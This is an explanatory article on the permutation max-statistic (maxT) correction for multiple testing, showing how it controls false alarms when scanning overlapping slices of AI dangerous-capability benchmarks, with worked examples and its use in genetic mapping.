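# Permutation max-statistic correction for slice-by-slice scans of AI evaluations

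## Why checking many slices raises false alarms

The permutation max-statistic correction keeps false alarms rare when someone runs many tests on one set of data. The statisticians Peter Westfall and Stanley Young developed it, and geneticists use it because they run many tests that overlap heavily. People who test AI models have the same problem. To find where a model is unexpectedly strong, an evaluator breaks down its results on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks) by topic, question format or some other shared property. Each such set of items is a slice, and one item can be in several slices. A scan computes a statistic for every slice and picks out the largest. With enough slices, the largest will look impressive even if the model has no special strength anywhere.

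### What the evaluations are for

The most important scans here are of dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Carter Musheno calls a skill dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm. In these tests, the model often has to answer exam questions about failed virology experiments or break into a piece of software.

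Developers compare the results with their own capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one gets stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, puts Astra at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI responded by isolating the model more strictly, encrypting copies of it and monitoring all its tool use. In biology, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a research model that met the lower "High" threshold and that OpenAI released only to approved organizations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones. Anthropic released that model with expanded biological safeguards.

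A signal is a result in a slice that suggests a dangerous capability and would prompt action of this kind. Acting on a false signal can shut legitimate biologists or security researchers out of a useful tool. Missing a real one may do far more harm, which affects how much evidence an alarm should require.

Evaluators check slices because an average can hide differences between them. Musheno expects most capabilities to emerge unevenly, with cybersecurity ahead of the life sciences, and performance can be just as uneven within one benchmark. Jo and Wilson (2025) observe in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* that AI evaluations almost always report aggregate accuracy, and that most report it as a single number with no measure of uncertainty.

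The Astra card contains a breakdown small enough to work through by hand. Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test, has 22 hacking challenges that each require the model to exploit a software flaw and recover a protected string of text. Astra succeeded on 10 of the 22, or 45.5%. It broke four of five runtimes (software that executes other programs), five of fourteen file parsers, and one of three egress proxies (gateways that control outgoing traffic). Someone who read only the average would miss the 80% success rate on runtimes.

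OpenAI lists these fractions without a p-value, and the card's cybersecurity section mentions no correction for the number of comparisons. These omissions are not errors in themselves, because OpenAI draws no special conclusion about runtimes, but they become a problem when a reader picks out the 80% and treats it as a finding.

Evaluators sometimes highlight the top result. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, ran four knowledge benchmarks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio highlighted the largest gain of the four, about nine percentage points over GPT-5.5 on World-Class Bio, a test of rare expert knowledge. That test has 96 questions, according to SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5, so nine points is roughly nine questions. When SecureBio later tested GPT-6 Astra, the score on the same benchmark was six points lower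 than Sol's. One would expect such a drop if luck had contributed to Sol's gain, but differences in training or in which questions each model refused could also explain it.

Older reports gave no more detail. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports with STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. All three included the Virology Capabilities Test, but only the report on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave labelled confidence intervals for it. None of the three stated concretely what result would have falsified its conclusion about the model's capabilities. This second gap matters more for a slice scan, because without a rule fixed in advance, nobody can tell how many different results would have counted as a signal.

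### From one test to many

A statistical test begins with a null hypothesis, the explanation that the evaluator hopes to rule out. For a slice, it might be that membership in the slice has nothing to do with whether the model succeeds. The evaluator chooses a test statistic, a number that tends to be larger when the null hypothesis is false, and calculates its p-value, the probability of a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers in many fields reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is 5% or less. When a slice's null hypothesis is true, this rule gives at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, in which the evaluator rejects the hypothesis and reports the slice as a signal.

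That 5% applies to one test. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, shows what happens to it over many. Suppose that all the null hypotheses are true, that the tests are independent and that each has exactly a 5% chance of a false alarm. One test stays silent with probability 0.95, and m tests all stay silent with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself m times. Writing α for the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

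1 − (1 − α)^m.

If a model performs equally well on every slice and each slice is tested independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% for 20 slices and 99.4% for 100. An evaluator who scans 100 slices of such a model should expect about five to look significant.

The family-wise error rate, or FWER, is the probability of at least one false alarm. The family is all the slices that the scan tested or could have reported. If a procedure holds the FWER at 5%, the scan as a whole has at most a 5% chance of raising any false alarms. This does not mean that any given alarm has a 95% chance of being real. As Hemerik points out, if every null hypothesis is true, every alarm is false, however rarely alarms occur.

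The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but slices of one benchmark seldom are. SRE-Bench, another test in the Astra card, asks a model to work out what compiled software does without its source code. Its 262 items come from 19 programs, written in four programming languages and belonging to four broad kinds, such as firmware and network protocols. Slicing by program, language and kind gives 27 slices, for which the formula predicts a 75% chance of at least one false alarm. But every item counts in three of those slices. A lucky run on one firmware program written in Rust raises the scores for that program, for Rust and for firmware, so false alarms tend to occur together. This makes a scan with no false alarms more likely than the formula predicts.

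The formula's error depends on how much the slices overlap. If 20 slices contained exactly the same items, the evaluator would be running one test 20 times, and the chance of a false alarm would be 5% instead of 64%. When slices share no items, the formula can instead underestimate the chance. The three categories of Sandbox Bench share a fixed total of ten successes, so a success in one category means one fewer for the others. False alarms then tend not to coincide, which makes a scan more likely to contain at least one. In the extreme case, 20 tests whose false alarms never coincided would produce one in every scan.

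Bonferroni's correction, the best-known remedy, divides the significance level α by the number of tests m and rejects a null hypothesis only if its p-value is at most α/m. If α is 5%, the threshold falls to 0.25% with 20 slices and to 0.05% with 100. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so m tests that each have at most an α/m chance of a false alarm have at most an α chance of producing any. This argument doesn't assume independence, so the guarantee holds whatever items the slices share.

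Bonferroni's correction can be stricter than necessary when slices are dependent. For 20 independent slices, it gives an FWER of 4.9%, almost exactly the 5% target. For 20 identical slices, the FWER is only 0.25%, so the threshold is twenty times stricter than it needs to be, and a real signal must be stronger to pass it. Most benchmarks fall between these two cases. Hemerik notes that under strong positive dependence a much looser threshold would still control the FWER, but that in practice the dependence is often unknown. Methods that shuffle the data can avoid this problem because the shuffled data have the same dependence as the real data.

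### A permutation test on one slice

The shuffling is easiest to follow on a single slice. Here are Astra's results on Sandbox Bench, with runtimes set against everything else:

| Targets | Succeeded | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtimes | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Parsers and proxies | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| All | 10 | 12 | 22 |

The success rate is 80% inside the slice and 35% outside it, a difference of 45 percentage points, which we call the lift. The null hypothesis is that the label "runtime" is unrelated to success. If that is true, any ten of the 22 targets were equally likely to be the ten successes, and four of them were runtimes by chance.

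A permutation test measures how large an accident that would be. It keeps the 22 outcomes as they are, deals the five "runtime" labels out to the targets again in every possible way, and recomputes the lift each time. There are 26,334 ways to choose five targets out of 22. Because the totals stay fixed, a larger lift simply means more successes among the five labelled targets, so counting those is enough:

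| Successes among the five labelled targets | Number of arrangements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 792 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 4,950 | 18.8% |
| 2 | 9,900 | 37.6% |
| 3 | 7,920 | 30.1% |
| 4 | 2,520 | 9.6% |
| 5 | 252 | 1.0% |

Four or more successes turn up in 2,772 arrangements, which gives a p-value of 10.5%. Random relabelling therefore produces a contrast at least as large as 80% against 35% about one time in ten. Five targets are too few to show much, since even five successes out of five would have had a p-value of 0.96%, which is low enough for a single test but fails Bonferroni's correction once the scan includes six slices.

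A small p-value would still have needed interpreting, because what a test can establish depends on what it compares. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, solved only one of the 22 targets, also a runtime. Runtimes may be easier to break, in which case a high score on them is weak evidence about Astra in particular.

An evaluator can enumerate every arrangement only for small tables. For larger benchmarks, the evaluator draws random shuffles, say 999, and adds the original arrangement to make 1,000. The smallest possible p-value is then 0.1%. Hemerik explains that leaving out the original could produce a p-value of zero, which no valid test can give. Under Bonferroni's correction, a slice in a scan of 100 needs a p-value of 0.05% or less to raise an alarm, so 1,000 arrangements could never produce one, and the evaluator would need at least 2,000.

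The test is valid if the data are exchangeable, meaning that when the null hypothesis is true, shuffling them in the stated way leaves their joint distribution unchanged. For Sandbox Bench, this means that if the label is irrelevant, every way of placing it was equally likely. The real arrangement is then a random draw from the 26,334 possible ones, so it lands among the most extreme 5% at most 5% of the time. This does not require normally distributed data or a large sample.

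Shuffling items one by one is valid only if individual items are interchangeable, and SRE-Bench shows how that can fail. Its 262 items come from only 19 programs, and a model that understands a program in one compiled form will probably succeed on its other forms, so successes cluster by program. Shuffling individual items breaks up these clusters and spreads the successes more evenly across slices, which makes the shuffled lifts smaller than those that chance produces in the real data. The evaluator then sets the threshold too low and gets false alarms. No correction for multiple tests fixes this, because the p-values it uses are already wrong.

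The 10.5% for runtimes also depends on the evaluator having chosen runtimes before seeing the results. An evaluator who chose them because they had the highest of the three success rates has in effect run three tests, and Bonferroni's correction can allow for that. Often, though, the number of tests is unknown. An evaluator, or a language model working as one, may read through the ten successes and twelve failures, notice something that the successes share, and only then define a slice based on it. The family of tests now includes every slice that the same reader might have defined if the results had been different. Nobody wrote those down, so there is no m to divide by. SecureBio faced a milder version of this problem in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which summarized a whole set of benchmarks together and found mixed changes without a distinct step up in biological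 capability.

Geneticists have a correction that accounts for overlap between tests and is less strict than Bonferroni's when the tests are correlated. Can it also keep false alarms rare when the evaluator chose the slices after seeing the results?

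## How the permutation max-statistic sets a threshold for all tests

An evaluator who scans 100 slices and reports the highest should compare it with the highest of 100 slices in shuffled data, which contain no signal. Comparing it with a typical shuffled slice makes it look more surprising than it is, because the evaluator chose it for being the highest. Westfall and Young set out a correction based on this idea in a 1993 book. Statisticians call the correction maxT, for the maximum of the test statistics.

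### The algorithm

The evaluator starts with a list of slices, a significance level α, and a test statistic that increases with the strength of the evidence against a slice's null hypothesis. Hemerik describes the procedure as follows.

1. Compute the statistic for every slice on the real data. Write the results in a column, with one row per slice.
2. Shuffle the data once, in a way that would make no difference if the null hypotheses were true. Recompute the statistics of all slices from this one shuffled dataset and write them in a second column.
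3. Repeat step 2 with new shuffles until the table has, say, 1,000 columns: one real and 999 shuffled.
4. Find the largest number in each column.
5. Take the (1 − α) quantile of these maxima as the threshold. This is the smallest value that at least a share 1 − α of the maxima do not exceed. With 1,000 columns and α at 5%, it is the 950th smallest maximum.
6. Report every slice whose real statistic is above the threshold.

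The correction depends on using the same shuffle for every slice in a column. If two slices share most of their items, a shuffle that raises one statistic will usually raise the other, as chance would in the real data. The threshold therefore accounts for the correlation between slices without the evaluator having to estimate it. If twenty slices are identical, their statistics are equal within each column, so the column maximum is that shared statistic and the threshold is the same as for a single test. If the twenty slices have little in common, their statistics vary more independently, so the column maxima tend to be larger and the threshold rises to about the Bonferroni level.

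### Two overlapping slices

A small example shows where the gain over Bonferroni comes from. Suppose two models take the same test and their results differ on eight questions. The new model wins questions 1 to 6, meaning it gets them right and the old model gets them wrong, and loses questions 7 and 8. Slice A contains questions 1 to 6, and slice B contains questions 3 to 8. The test statistic is net wins, or wins minus losses. Slice A has six net wins, and slice B has two, from four wins and two losses.

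The null hypothesis for a slice is that the two models are interchangeable on its questions, so each disagreement was equally likely to favor either model. The evaluator simulates this by swapping the models' results, which turns a win into a loss and vice versa, for every possible combination of questions. Hemerik traces this method, called sign-flipping, to Ronald Fisher, who applied it in 1935 to Charles Darwin's measurements of paired maize plants. Eight questions have 2^8 = 256 combinations of wins and losses, all equally likely if the null hypotheses are true and the questions are independent.

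Slice A reaches six net wins only if the new model wins all six of its questions. This happens in four of the 256 arrangements, because questions 7 and 8 can go either way. Taken alone, slice A has a p-value of 4/256, or 1.6%. Bonferroni's correction for two slices doubles this to 8/256, or 3.1%. MaxT instead counts the arrangements in which at least one of the slices reaches six:

| Slices with six net wins | Arrangements |
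|---|---|
| A only | 3 |
| B only | 3 |
| Both | 1 |
| Neither | 249 |

At least one slice reaches six in seven of the 256 arrangements, so the corrected p-value is 2.7%. In one of those seven, the new model wins all eight questions and both slices reach six. Bonferroni's correction counts that arrangement twice, once for each slice, while maxT counts it once. Shuffling the two slices separately would have ignored their overlap, and the chance that at least one reached six would have been 1 − (63/64)², or 3.1%.

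The gain here is small because the two slices rarely reach their extremes together, even though they share four questions. With more tests and stronger overlap, the gain can change which tests are significant. Hemerik tests whether the fuel economy of five car models is related to any of ten other features, such as engine size and weight. Five cars have only 120 possible orderings, and no feature has a p-value below 1/60, so the smallest Bonferroni-corrected p-value is 1/6, too large to be significant at the 10% level. At the same level, maxT sets a threshold of 0.931 for the absolute correlation, and two features exceed it, at 0.953 and 0.941.

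Both slices in the eight-question example have six questions, so their net wins are comparable. Slices of different sizes need a common scale. In a slice of 100 disagreements, luck alone often produces ten net wins or more. If an evaluator scanned that slice together with slice A, the large slice would set a threshold that six questions could never reach. False alarms would still be rare, but the scan could not detect effects in small slices. Dividing net wins by the square root of the number of disagreements solves most of the problem, because it gives every slice the same spread under the null hypothesis. Another solution is to use the smallest p-value in each column. Westfall and Young also proposed this version, under the name minP, and *Power and Stability Properties of Resampling-Based Multiple Testing Procedures* defines both versions. Computing minP doesn't have to involve a second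 round of shuffling, since the table already shows how each slice's statistic varies by chance.

### Adjusted p-values and the number of shuffles

A threshold gives only a yes or no for each slice. An adjusted p-value contains more information: it is the smallest α at which the procedure would still report the slice. For a slice with observed statistic t and a scan with B random shuffles, it is

(1 + number of shuffled maxima at least as large as t) / (B + 1).

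The 1 in both the numerator and the denominator represents the real data, which count as one of the arrangements. If 26 of 999 shuffled maxima equal or exceed t, the adjusted p-value is 27/1,000, or 2.7%. This p-value is already corrected for the number of slices, so the evaluator compares it directly with α.

Romano and Wolf (2005), in *Exact and Approximate Stepdown Methods for Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, show that p-values of this form are valid for any number of shuffles, B. This is because, as in the test of a single slice, the real data are one of B + 1 interchangeable draws if the null hypotheses are true. Using too few shuffles can make the test miss a real effect, but it doesn't produce extra false alarms.

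The smallest possible adjusted p-value is 1/(B + 1), so at a 5% level the evaluator needs at least 19 shuffles to report any slice as significant, however many slices there are. With Bonferroni's correction, the minimum grows from 2,000 arrangements for 100 slices to 200,000 for 10,000. MaxT avoids this growth because it estimates how often the whole scan produces a maximum this large, and the probabilities of interest are around 5%. Bonferroni's correction requires estimating a much smaller tail probability for each slice.

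Nineteen shuffles would still be a poor choice, because another 19 could easily give a different answer. When the exact adjusted p-value is 5%, an estimate from 999 shuffles has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, and one from 9,999 shuffles about 0.2. A slice with an estimated adjusted p-value of 4.6% from 999 shuffles might come out above 5% in a second run. The evaluator should fix B and the random seed in advance, because an evaluator who can rerun the shuffles until a borderline slice passes is no longer holding the error rate to 5%. More shuffles usually take little compute, because they reuse the stored results instead of running the model again.

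### The step-down version

The single-step procedure described so far uses one threshold for all slices. Once it has rejected the null hypothesis for the top slice, the threshold no longer has to account for false alarms on that slice. The step-down version therefore deletes the rows of all rejected hypotheses, recomputes the column maxima from the remaining rows, and tests the remaining slices against the new threshold. It repeats these steps until no more hypotheses are rejected.

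Hemerik has an exercise with three hypotheses and five columns that is small enough to do by eye. The first column contains the real statistics:

| Hypothesis | Real data | Shuffle 1 | Shuffle 2 | Shuffle 3 | Shuffle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Column maximum | 6.3 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 4.4 |

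With only five columns, the smallest possible p-value is 20%, so the exercise sets α at 0.2. The threshold is then 6.2, the smallest value that at least four of the five maxima do not exceed. The single-step version rejects only Hypothesis 2, whose statistic of 6.3 is above the threshold. Hypothesis 1 is not rejected because its statistic is exactly 6.2.

The step-down version now deletes row 2. The column maxima become 6.2, 6.0, 4.4, 5.7 and 4.4, and the threshold falls to 6.0. Hypothesis 1 now passes. It failed in the first round only because of hypothesis 2's value of 6.2 in shuffle 2. Deleting hypothesis 1's row leaves only hypothesis 3. Its statistic of 3.5 is below the new threshold of 4.4, so the procedure stops with two rejections.

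To calculate step-down adjusted p-values, the evaluator ranks the slices from the largest real statistic to the smallest and computes each p-value from the slices at or below that rank. If a p-value is smaller than the one ranked above it, the evaluator raises it to match, so that no slice can pass when a higher-ranked one has failed. In the exercise, the single-step values for hypotheses 2, 1 and 3 are 0.2, 0.4 and 1, and the step-down values are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8.

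Holm's procedure improves on Bonferroni's correction in the same way. It compares the smallest p-value with α/m and, after r rejections, the remaining p-values with α/(m − r). Holm's thresholds have to be valid under the worst possible dependence between the tests, while maxT uses the shuffled data to account for the dependence. Hemerik finds that, on one set of bacterial data with 4,088 genes, maxT rejects 74 hypotheses and Holm's procedure rejects 53. Goeman and Solari, in *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012), treat Holm's procedure and Romano and Wolf's resampling method as members of a single class, in which each round of rejections determines the thresholds for the next.

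The class also includes closed testing, a general recipe for controlling the FWER. To reject one hypothesis by closed testing, an evaluator must reject every combination of hypotheses that includes it. Each combination is the claim that all its members are true. For hypothesis 1 in the exercise, this means testing it alone, with hypothesis 2, with hypothesis 3, and with both. Three hypotheses have seven combinations, and 20 have more than a million. Hemerik proves that step-down maxT makes the same decisions on the individual hypotheses as a closed test that uses the maximum for every combination, but it needs at most one round per hypothesis. The shortcut works because adding lower-ranked hypotheses to a combination leaves its real maximum unchanged and never lowers its threshold. If the evaluator can reject the largest combination with a given top-ranked hypothesis, they can therefore reject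 all the smaller ones with the same top-ranked hypothesis.

### Ties in pass/fail results

Benchmarks often score each item as a pass or a fail, so the statistics can take only a few values. In the eight-question example, the maximum is six in 2.7% of the arrangements and four or more in 16.8%, so no threshold gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%. To stay below 5%, the threshold has to be six. The false-alarm rate is then 2.7%, and the scan is less able to detect real signals than it would be at the 5% the evaluator was willing to accept.

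*Power improvements and exact shortcuts for closed permutation maxT testing* (Corradini, Wright and colleagues, 2026) offers two remedies. One is to draw a random number between 0 and 1 and count only that fraction of the ties, using the same number for every combination of hypotheses. This keeps the guarantee on average over the draws. But two evaluators with identical data can then reach different decisions, which would be hard to defend if the decision were whether to restrict a model.

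Their other remedy uses the second-largest statistic to break ties in the largest. Suppose that the new model had also won question 7. Slice A would still have six net wins, but slice B would now have four. Ordinary maxT would still give slice A an adjusted p-value of 7/256. The tie-breaking version counts only arrangements in which one slice has six net wins and the other has at least four. There are five of these, so the adjusted p-value falls to 5/256, or 2.0%. The method keeps every rejection that classical step-down maxT makes and doesn't need an extra random number. It does require more computation, since 100 slices involve 5,050 combinations instead of 100. In simulations with rare binary outcomes, Corradini and colleagues found that both remedies detected more real effects than ordinary maxT, and that tie-breaking often did better than the random number when there were many tests.

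### Why the false-alarm rate holds

The guarantee has a short proof. Suppose that some of the null hypotheses are true and others false. The evaluator doesn't know which are true, but the proof can still refer to them as a group. Hemerik assumes only that shuffling the data doesn't change the joint distribution of the statistics in this group.

1. Imagine a table that contains only the rows of the true null hypotheses. Take its column maxima and their (1 − α) quantile, and call that quantile the ideal threshold. Nobody can compute it in practice.
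2. By assumption, the real column of this smaller table is interchangeable with the shuffled ones. Its maximum is therefore above the ideal threshold with probability at most α, for the same reason that an ordinary permutation test on one slice is valid.
3. The evaluator's table has additional rows, for the false null hypotheses. Extra rows can raise a column's maximum but never lower it, so the evaluator's threshold is at least as high as the ideal one.
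4. Suppose that the real maximum in step 2 is not above the ideal threshold. Then no true null hypothesis is above the evaluator's threshold either, and the first round produces no false alarm.
5. In that case, every row that the step-down version deletes after the first round belongs to a false null hypothesis. The remaining table still contains all the true ones, so its threshold is still at least as high as the ideal one. The same holds in every later round.

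A false alarm can therefore occur only if the real maximum in step 2 is above the ideal threshold, which has a probability of at most α. Further rounds don't add to this probability, because a false alarm in any round requires the same event. The argument holds however the slices overlap, however many there are and whatever distributions their statistics have. With a random sample of shuffles, the result still holds on average over the draws.

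However, the table must have a row for every slice in the family. If the evaluator leaves out a slice that could have raised an alarm, step 3 fails because the threshold may be lower than the ideal one.

### When some of the signals are real

Step 2 requires the shuffle to be valid for the true null hypotheses even when others are false. This requirement separates weak from strong control of the FWER. A procedure has weak control if it keeps false alarms rare when every null hypothesis is true, and strong control if it keeps them rare whichever null hypotheses are true. Weak control is of little use in a scan for dangerous capabilities. If a model has become better at writing exploits, at least one null hypothesis is false, and a procedure with only weak control is no longer guaranteed to limit the chance of a false alarm about biology.

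Romano and Wolf construct a case in which a threshold set by assuming no real effects produces too many false alarms. When neither effect is real, their two test statistics are independent and standard normal, and a threshold of 1.95 for the larger one gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. But a real effect in the second test increases the spread of the first statistic, by an amount that depends on a constant in their formula. If the constant is 5 and the second effect is half as large as the threshold, the first statistic's standard deviation rises from 1 to about 30, and the procedure falsely rejects the first null hypothesis about 47% of the time.

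Westfall and Young ruled out such cases with an assumption called subset pivotality. It requires that the joint distribution of the statistics for any set of true null hypotheses be the same whether the remaining hypotheses are true or false. The evaluator can then simulate the case where every null hypothesis is true and use the resulting thresholds for any subset.

The assumption often holds when each statistic uses only its own part of the data. In a trial that takes many measurements from each patient in two groups and tests each measurement for a difference, shuffling patients between the groups removes any real difference in blood pressure. This doesn't affect the cholesterol test, because that test doesn't use blood pressure. Similarly, in the eight-question example, if the new model is really better at questions 1 and 2, slice A's null hypothesis is false, but slice B's net wins have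 the same distribution as before because slice B doesn't contain those questions.

Corradini and colleagues point out that the measurements whose null hypotheses are true must have the same joint distribution in both groups. If cholesterol and heart rate rise and fall together in one group but vary independently in the other, shuffling patients mixes the two patterns. The shuffled maxima then follow the wrong distribution, even if each measurement, taken alone, has the same distribution in both groups.

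Correlations are the standard case in which subset pivotality fails. Suppose someone tests each pair of three variables for a correlation. The second and third variables are related to each other, but the first is unrelated to both. The two null hypotheses about the first variable are then true, and their test statistics are correlated because the second and third variables are. If all three null hypotheses were true, those two statistics would be uncorrelated in large samples. Shuffling each variable separately simulates the case where all three are true, so it gives the wrong joint distribution for the two statistics. Romano and Wolf note that Westfall and Young acknowledged this limit.

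Another failure could easily arise in AI evaluation. Romano and Wolf consider a researcher who compares several treatments with one control group. If no treatment works, every result could equally have come from any group, so the researcher can shuffle them all together. If one treatment works, including its results in the shuffle can distort even the tests of treatments that do nothing. An evaluator who compares several new models with one old model would make the same mistake by shuffling all their results together. Shuffling results only among the groups under test is valid for each combination, but the thresholds may then rise when rows are removed. To be safe in a small sample, the evaluator has to calculate a threshold for every combination instead of using the shortcut.

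Subset pivotality is a stronger condition than the proof needs. Romano and Wolf reduce strong control to two conditions, which are steps 2 and 3 of the proof above. The test must have the right error rate when applied to exactly the set of true null hypotheses, and adding hypotheses to that set must never lower the threshold. To show that these conditions are weaker, they change their earlier example so that a real effect in one test reduces the spread of the other test's statistic. Subset pivotality still fails, because the distribution of the true null hypothesis's statistic depends on whether the other hypothesis is false. But the change makes false alarms rarer, so the FWER stays under control. When every combination can use the same shuffles, the threshold condition always holds, because adding rows never lowers the maximum.

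Later work loosens the requirement in other ways. Westfall and Troendle (2008), in *Multiple Testing with Minimal Assumptions*, present resampling methods that have strong control under fewer assumptions about the data. According to *High-dimensional simultaneous inference with the bootstrap* (2016), a restricted form of subset pivotality is enough for methods based on a maximum. Shuffling may not exactly test hypotheses about averages alone. For these, Romano and Wolf offer a bootstrap version that is approximately valid in large samples.

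Descriptions of the method seem to disagree about whether it guarantees strong control. *Significant subgraph mining for neural network inference with multiple comparisons correction* reports that the Westfall-Young correction generally guarantees only weak control, and that subset pivotality is sufficient but not necessary for strong control. Hemerik states strong control as a theorem. The two accounts are compatible because Hemerik's theorem assumes that shuffling leaves the true null hypotheses' statistics unchanged. Whether a particular scan has strong control depends on whether its shuffle satisfies that assumption.

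### How close the threshold is to the best possible

A procedure that never rejects a null hypothesis raises no false alarms, so a useful one also needs power, the ability to reject null hypotheses that are false. In *Asymptotic Optimality of the Westfall-Young Permutation Procedure for Multiple Testing Under Dependence*, Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011) compare maxT with a hypothetical oracle that knows which null hypotheses are true and how their statistics depend on each other, and that uses the most lenient single threshold that keeps the FWER at α. They prove that as the number of tests grows, the maxT threshold becomes at least as lenient as that of an oracle working at any level slightly below α. So with very many tests, no other single threshold can detect noticeably more without pushing the FWER above α.

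The theorem has three conditions on the structure of the tests:

- The tests fall into blocks, and the true null hypotheses in different blocks are independent.
- The number of false null hypotheses is very small compared with the number of blocks.
- The largest block is small compared with the square root of the number of blocks.

It also requires that shuffling not change the joint distribution of the p-values of the true null hypotheses, that these p-values be uniformly distributed, and that every test's shuffled p-values be close to uniform. Permutation tests meet the last condition by construction.

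Suppose there are 1,000 tests in 100 blocks of ten, and the tests in each block are perfectly correlated. There are effectively only 100 different tests, but Bonferroni's correction divides α by 1,000, which reduces the actual FWER from 5% to about 0.5%. MaxT gives the right threshold without anyone having to specify the blocks. In simulations with ten real effects among 100 to 10,000 tests, Meinshausen and colleagues found that maxT had 20% to 250% more power than Holm's procedure, with the largest gain when there were many, highly correlated tests. The step-down version hardly improved on the single-step one, because removing ten rows out of thousands barely changes the maximum.

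The slices of an AI benchmark may not meet these conditions. The 27 slices of SRE-Bench, for example, overlap across programs, languages and kinds of software, so they do not separate into independent blocks. Real differences can also be common, since a new model may beat the old one on most of a benchmark. The step-down version can then change the results noticeably because it removes many rows.

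If these conditions fail, the theorem no longer guarantees the best possible power, but the false-alarm guarantee still holds because it depends only on the shuffle. Power may still be close to the best possible, since maxT also came close to the oracle in simulations where correlations faded gradually from one test to the next, without any blocks. Even when the conditions hold, the theorem takes the test statistic as given, so an evaluator who picks a statistic that is insensitive to the capability in question can miss it despite an optimal threshold.

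## How genetics uses the correction

A genetic study that looks for the causes of a trait has much the same structure as a slice scan. Each individual has one outcome, such as a height or a diagnosis, and researchers can group the individuals in many overlapping ways, one for each genetic variant or combination of variants. They report the grouping that best separates the outcomes. Geneticists have used the max-statistic for such searches since the 1990s and have learned where it fails.

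### Shuffling trait values in plant crosses

Plant breeders often want to know which parts of the genome influence a trait that varies by degrees, such as the thickness of a rice plant's roots. They cross two varieties and read the descendants' DNA at markers, which are positions where the parent varieties differ. If a gene that affects root thickness lies near a marker, plants with one parent's version of the marker will tend to have thicker roots than plants with the other's. By the early 1990s, software could test every marker and many points in between, but researchers had no reliable threshold for judging whether the largest result was due to chance, because the available formulas relied on assumptions that real experiments seldom met.

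Churchill and Doerge (1994), in *Empirical Threshold Values for Quantitative Trait Mapping*, estimated the significance threshold from the data, using single-step maxT with markers in place of slices. They randomly shuffled the trait values among the plants 1,000 times, keeping each plant's marker data unchanged, and recorded the largest statistic in the genome each time.

Tests at neighboring markers give nearly the same result because plants inherit chromosomes in long stretches. A plant with one parent's version of a marker usually has that parent's version of the markers close to it. The shuffle reassigns trait values among the plants but leaves each plant's markers unchanged, so every shuffled dataset has exactly the same correlations between markers as the real one, along with the same missing readings and lopsided inheritance ratios.

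Churchill and Doerge tried the method on two real crosses. They used the LOD score for the first and an ordinary t statistic for the second, a rice cross. The LOD score is the base-10 logarithm of how many times more likely the data are with a relevant gene at the tested position than without one.

| Data | Statistic | 5% threshold, one position | 5% threshold, whole genome | Largest real value |
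|---|---|---|---|---|
| 333 plants, 12 markers | LOD | 1.34 | 2.51 | 8.93 |
| 203 rice lines, 147 markers | t | 1.98 | 3.60 | 9.04 |

Both crosses contained a clear effect, but the correlation between markers helped more in the first. There, a LOD score of 2.51 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.3%, which Bonferroni's correction would require for 16 tests, but the scan computed scores at many more positions because it moved along the genome in small steps. For the rice, Bonferroni's threshold for 147 t-tests would have been about 3.65, so shuffling gained almost nothing over Bonferroni, presumably because the markers were spread thinly over the whole genome.

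A simulated cross shows the effect of marker density more directly. It had four chromosomes of equal length, two with 50 markers and two with 10. Having 50 markers instead of 10 raised a chromosome's threshold only from about 1.6 to about 1.8. One chromosome of each kind contained a real gene, but its threshold was practically the same as its counterpart's because the shuffle destroyed the real association.

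The computation for the first cross took about 23 hours on a 1990s workstation. To check whether 1,000 shuffles were enough, Churchill and Doerge repeated the rice analysis ten times. The standard error was 0.02 for the 5% threshold and 0.06 for the 1% threshold, so they suggested as many as 10,000 shuffles for the 1% threshold. An online lesson for geneticists, *Finding Significant Peaks via Permutation*, still teaches the method with 1,000 shuffles and the maximum LOD score.

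### Millions of markers and skewed traits

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests markers, often millions of them, in a population instead of a cross. Some members of a population are more closely related than others, so many studies use a linear mixed model. This model treats the trait as the sum of the tested marker's effect, a background component that is more similar between closer relatives, and random noise.

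John, Ankenbrand and colleagues combined this model with maxT in a program called permGWAS, described in *Efficient permutation-based genome-wide association studies for normal and skewed phenotypic distributions* (2022). The program shuffles the trait values and re-estimates the background component for each shuffle. They ran it on 516 traits of thale cress, a small plant that geneticists study widely, with about three million markers and 100 shuffles per trait.

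The permutation threshold was stricter than Bonferroni's for 293 of the 516 traits and looser for the other 223. Correlation between neighboring markers should make it looser, but noise that isn't normal can make it stricter. Bonferroni's guarantee requires valid p-values, and the model's p-values are valid only if the noise is roughly normal. Just 90 traits were consistent with a normal distribution. If a trait has a few extreme values and a plant with one of them carries a very rare variant, the model can produce a tiny p-value for that variant by accident. The shuffled data contain the same extreme values and rare variants, so they produce such accidents too, which makes the threshold stricter. For one skewed trait, the threshold was a p-value of 10⁻¹⁶. It loosened to 10⁻¹⁰ when John and colleagues left out variants with fewer than ten copies in the sample.

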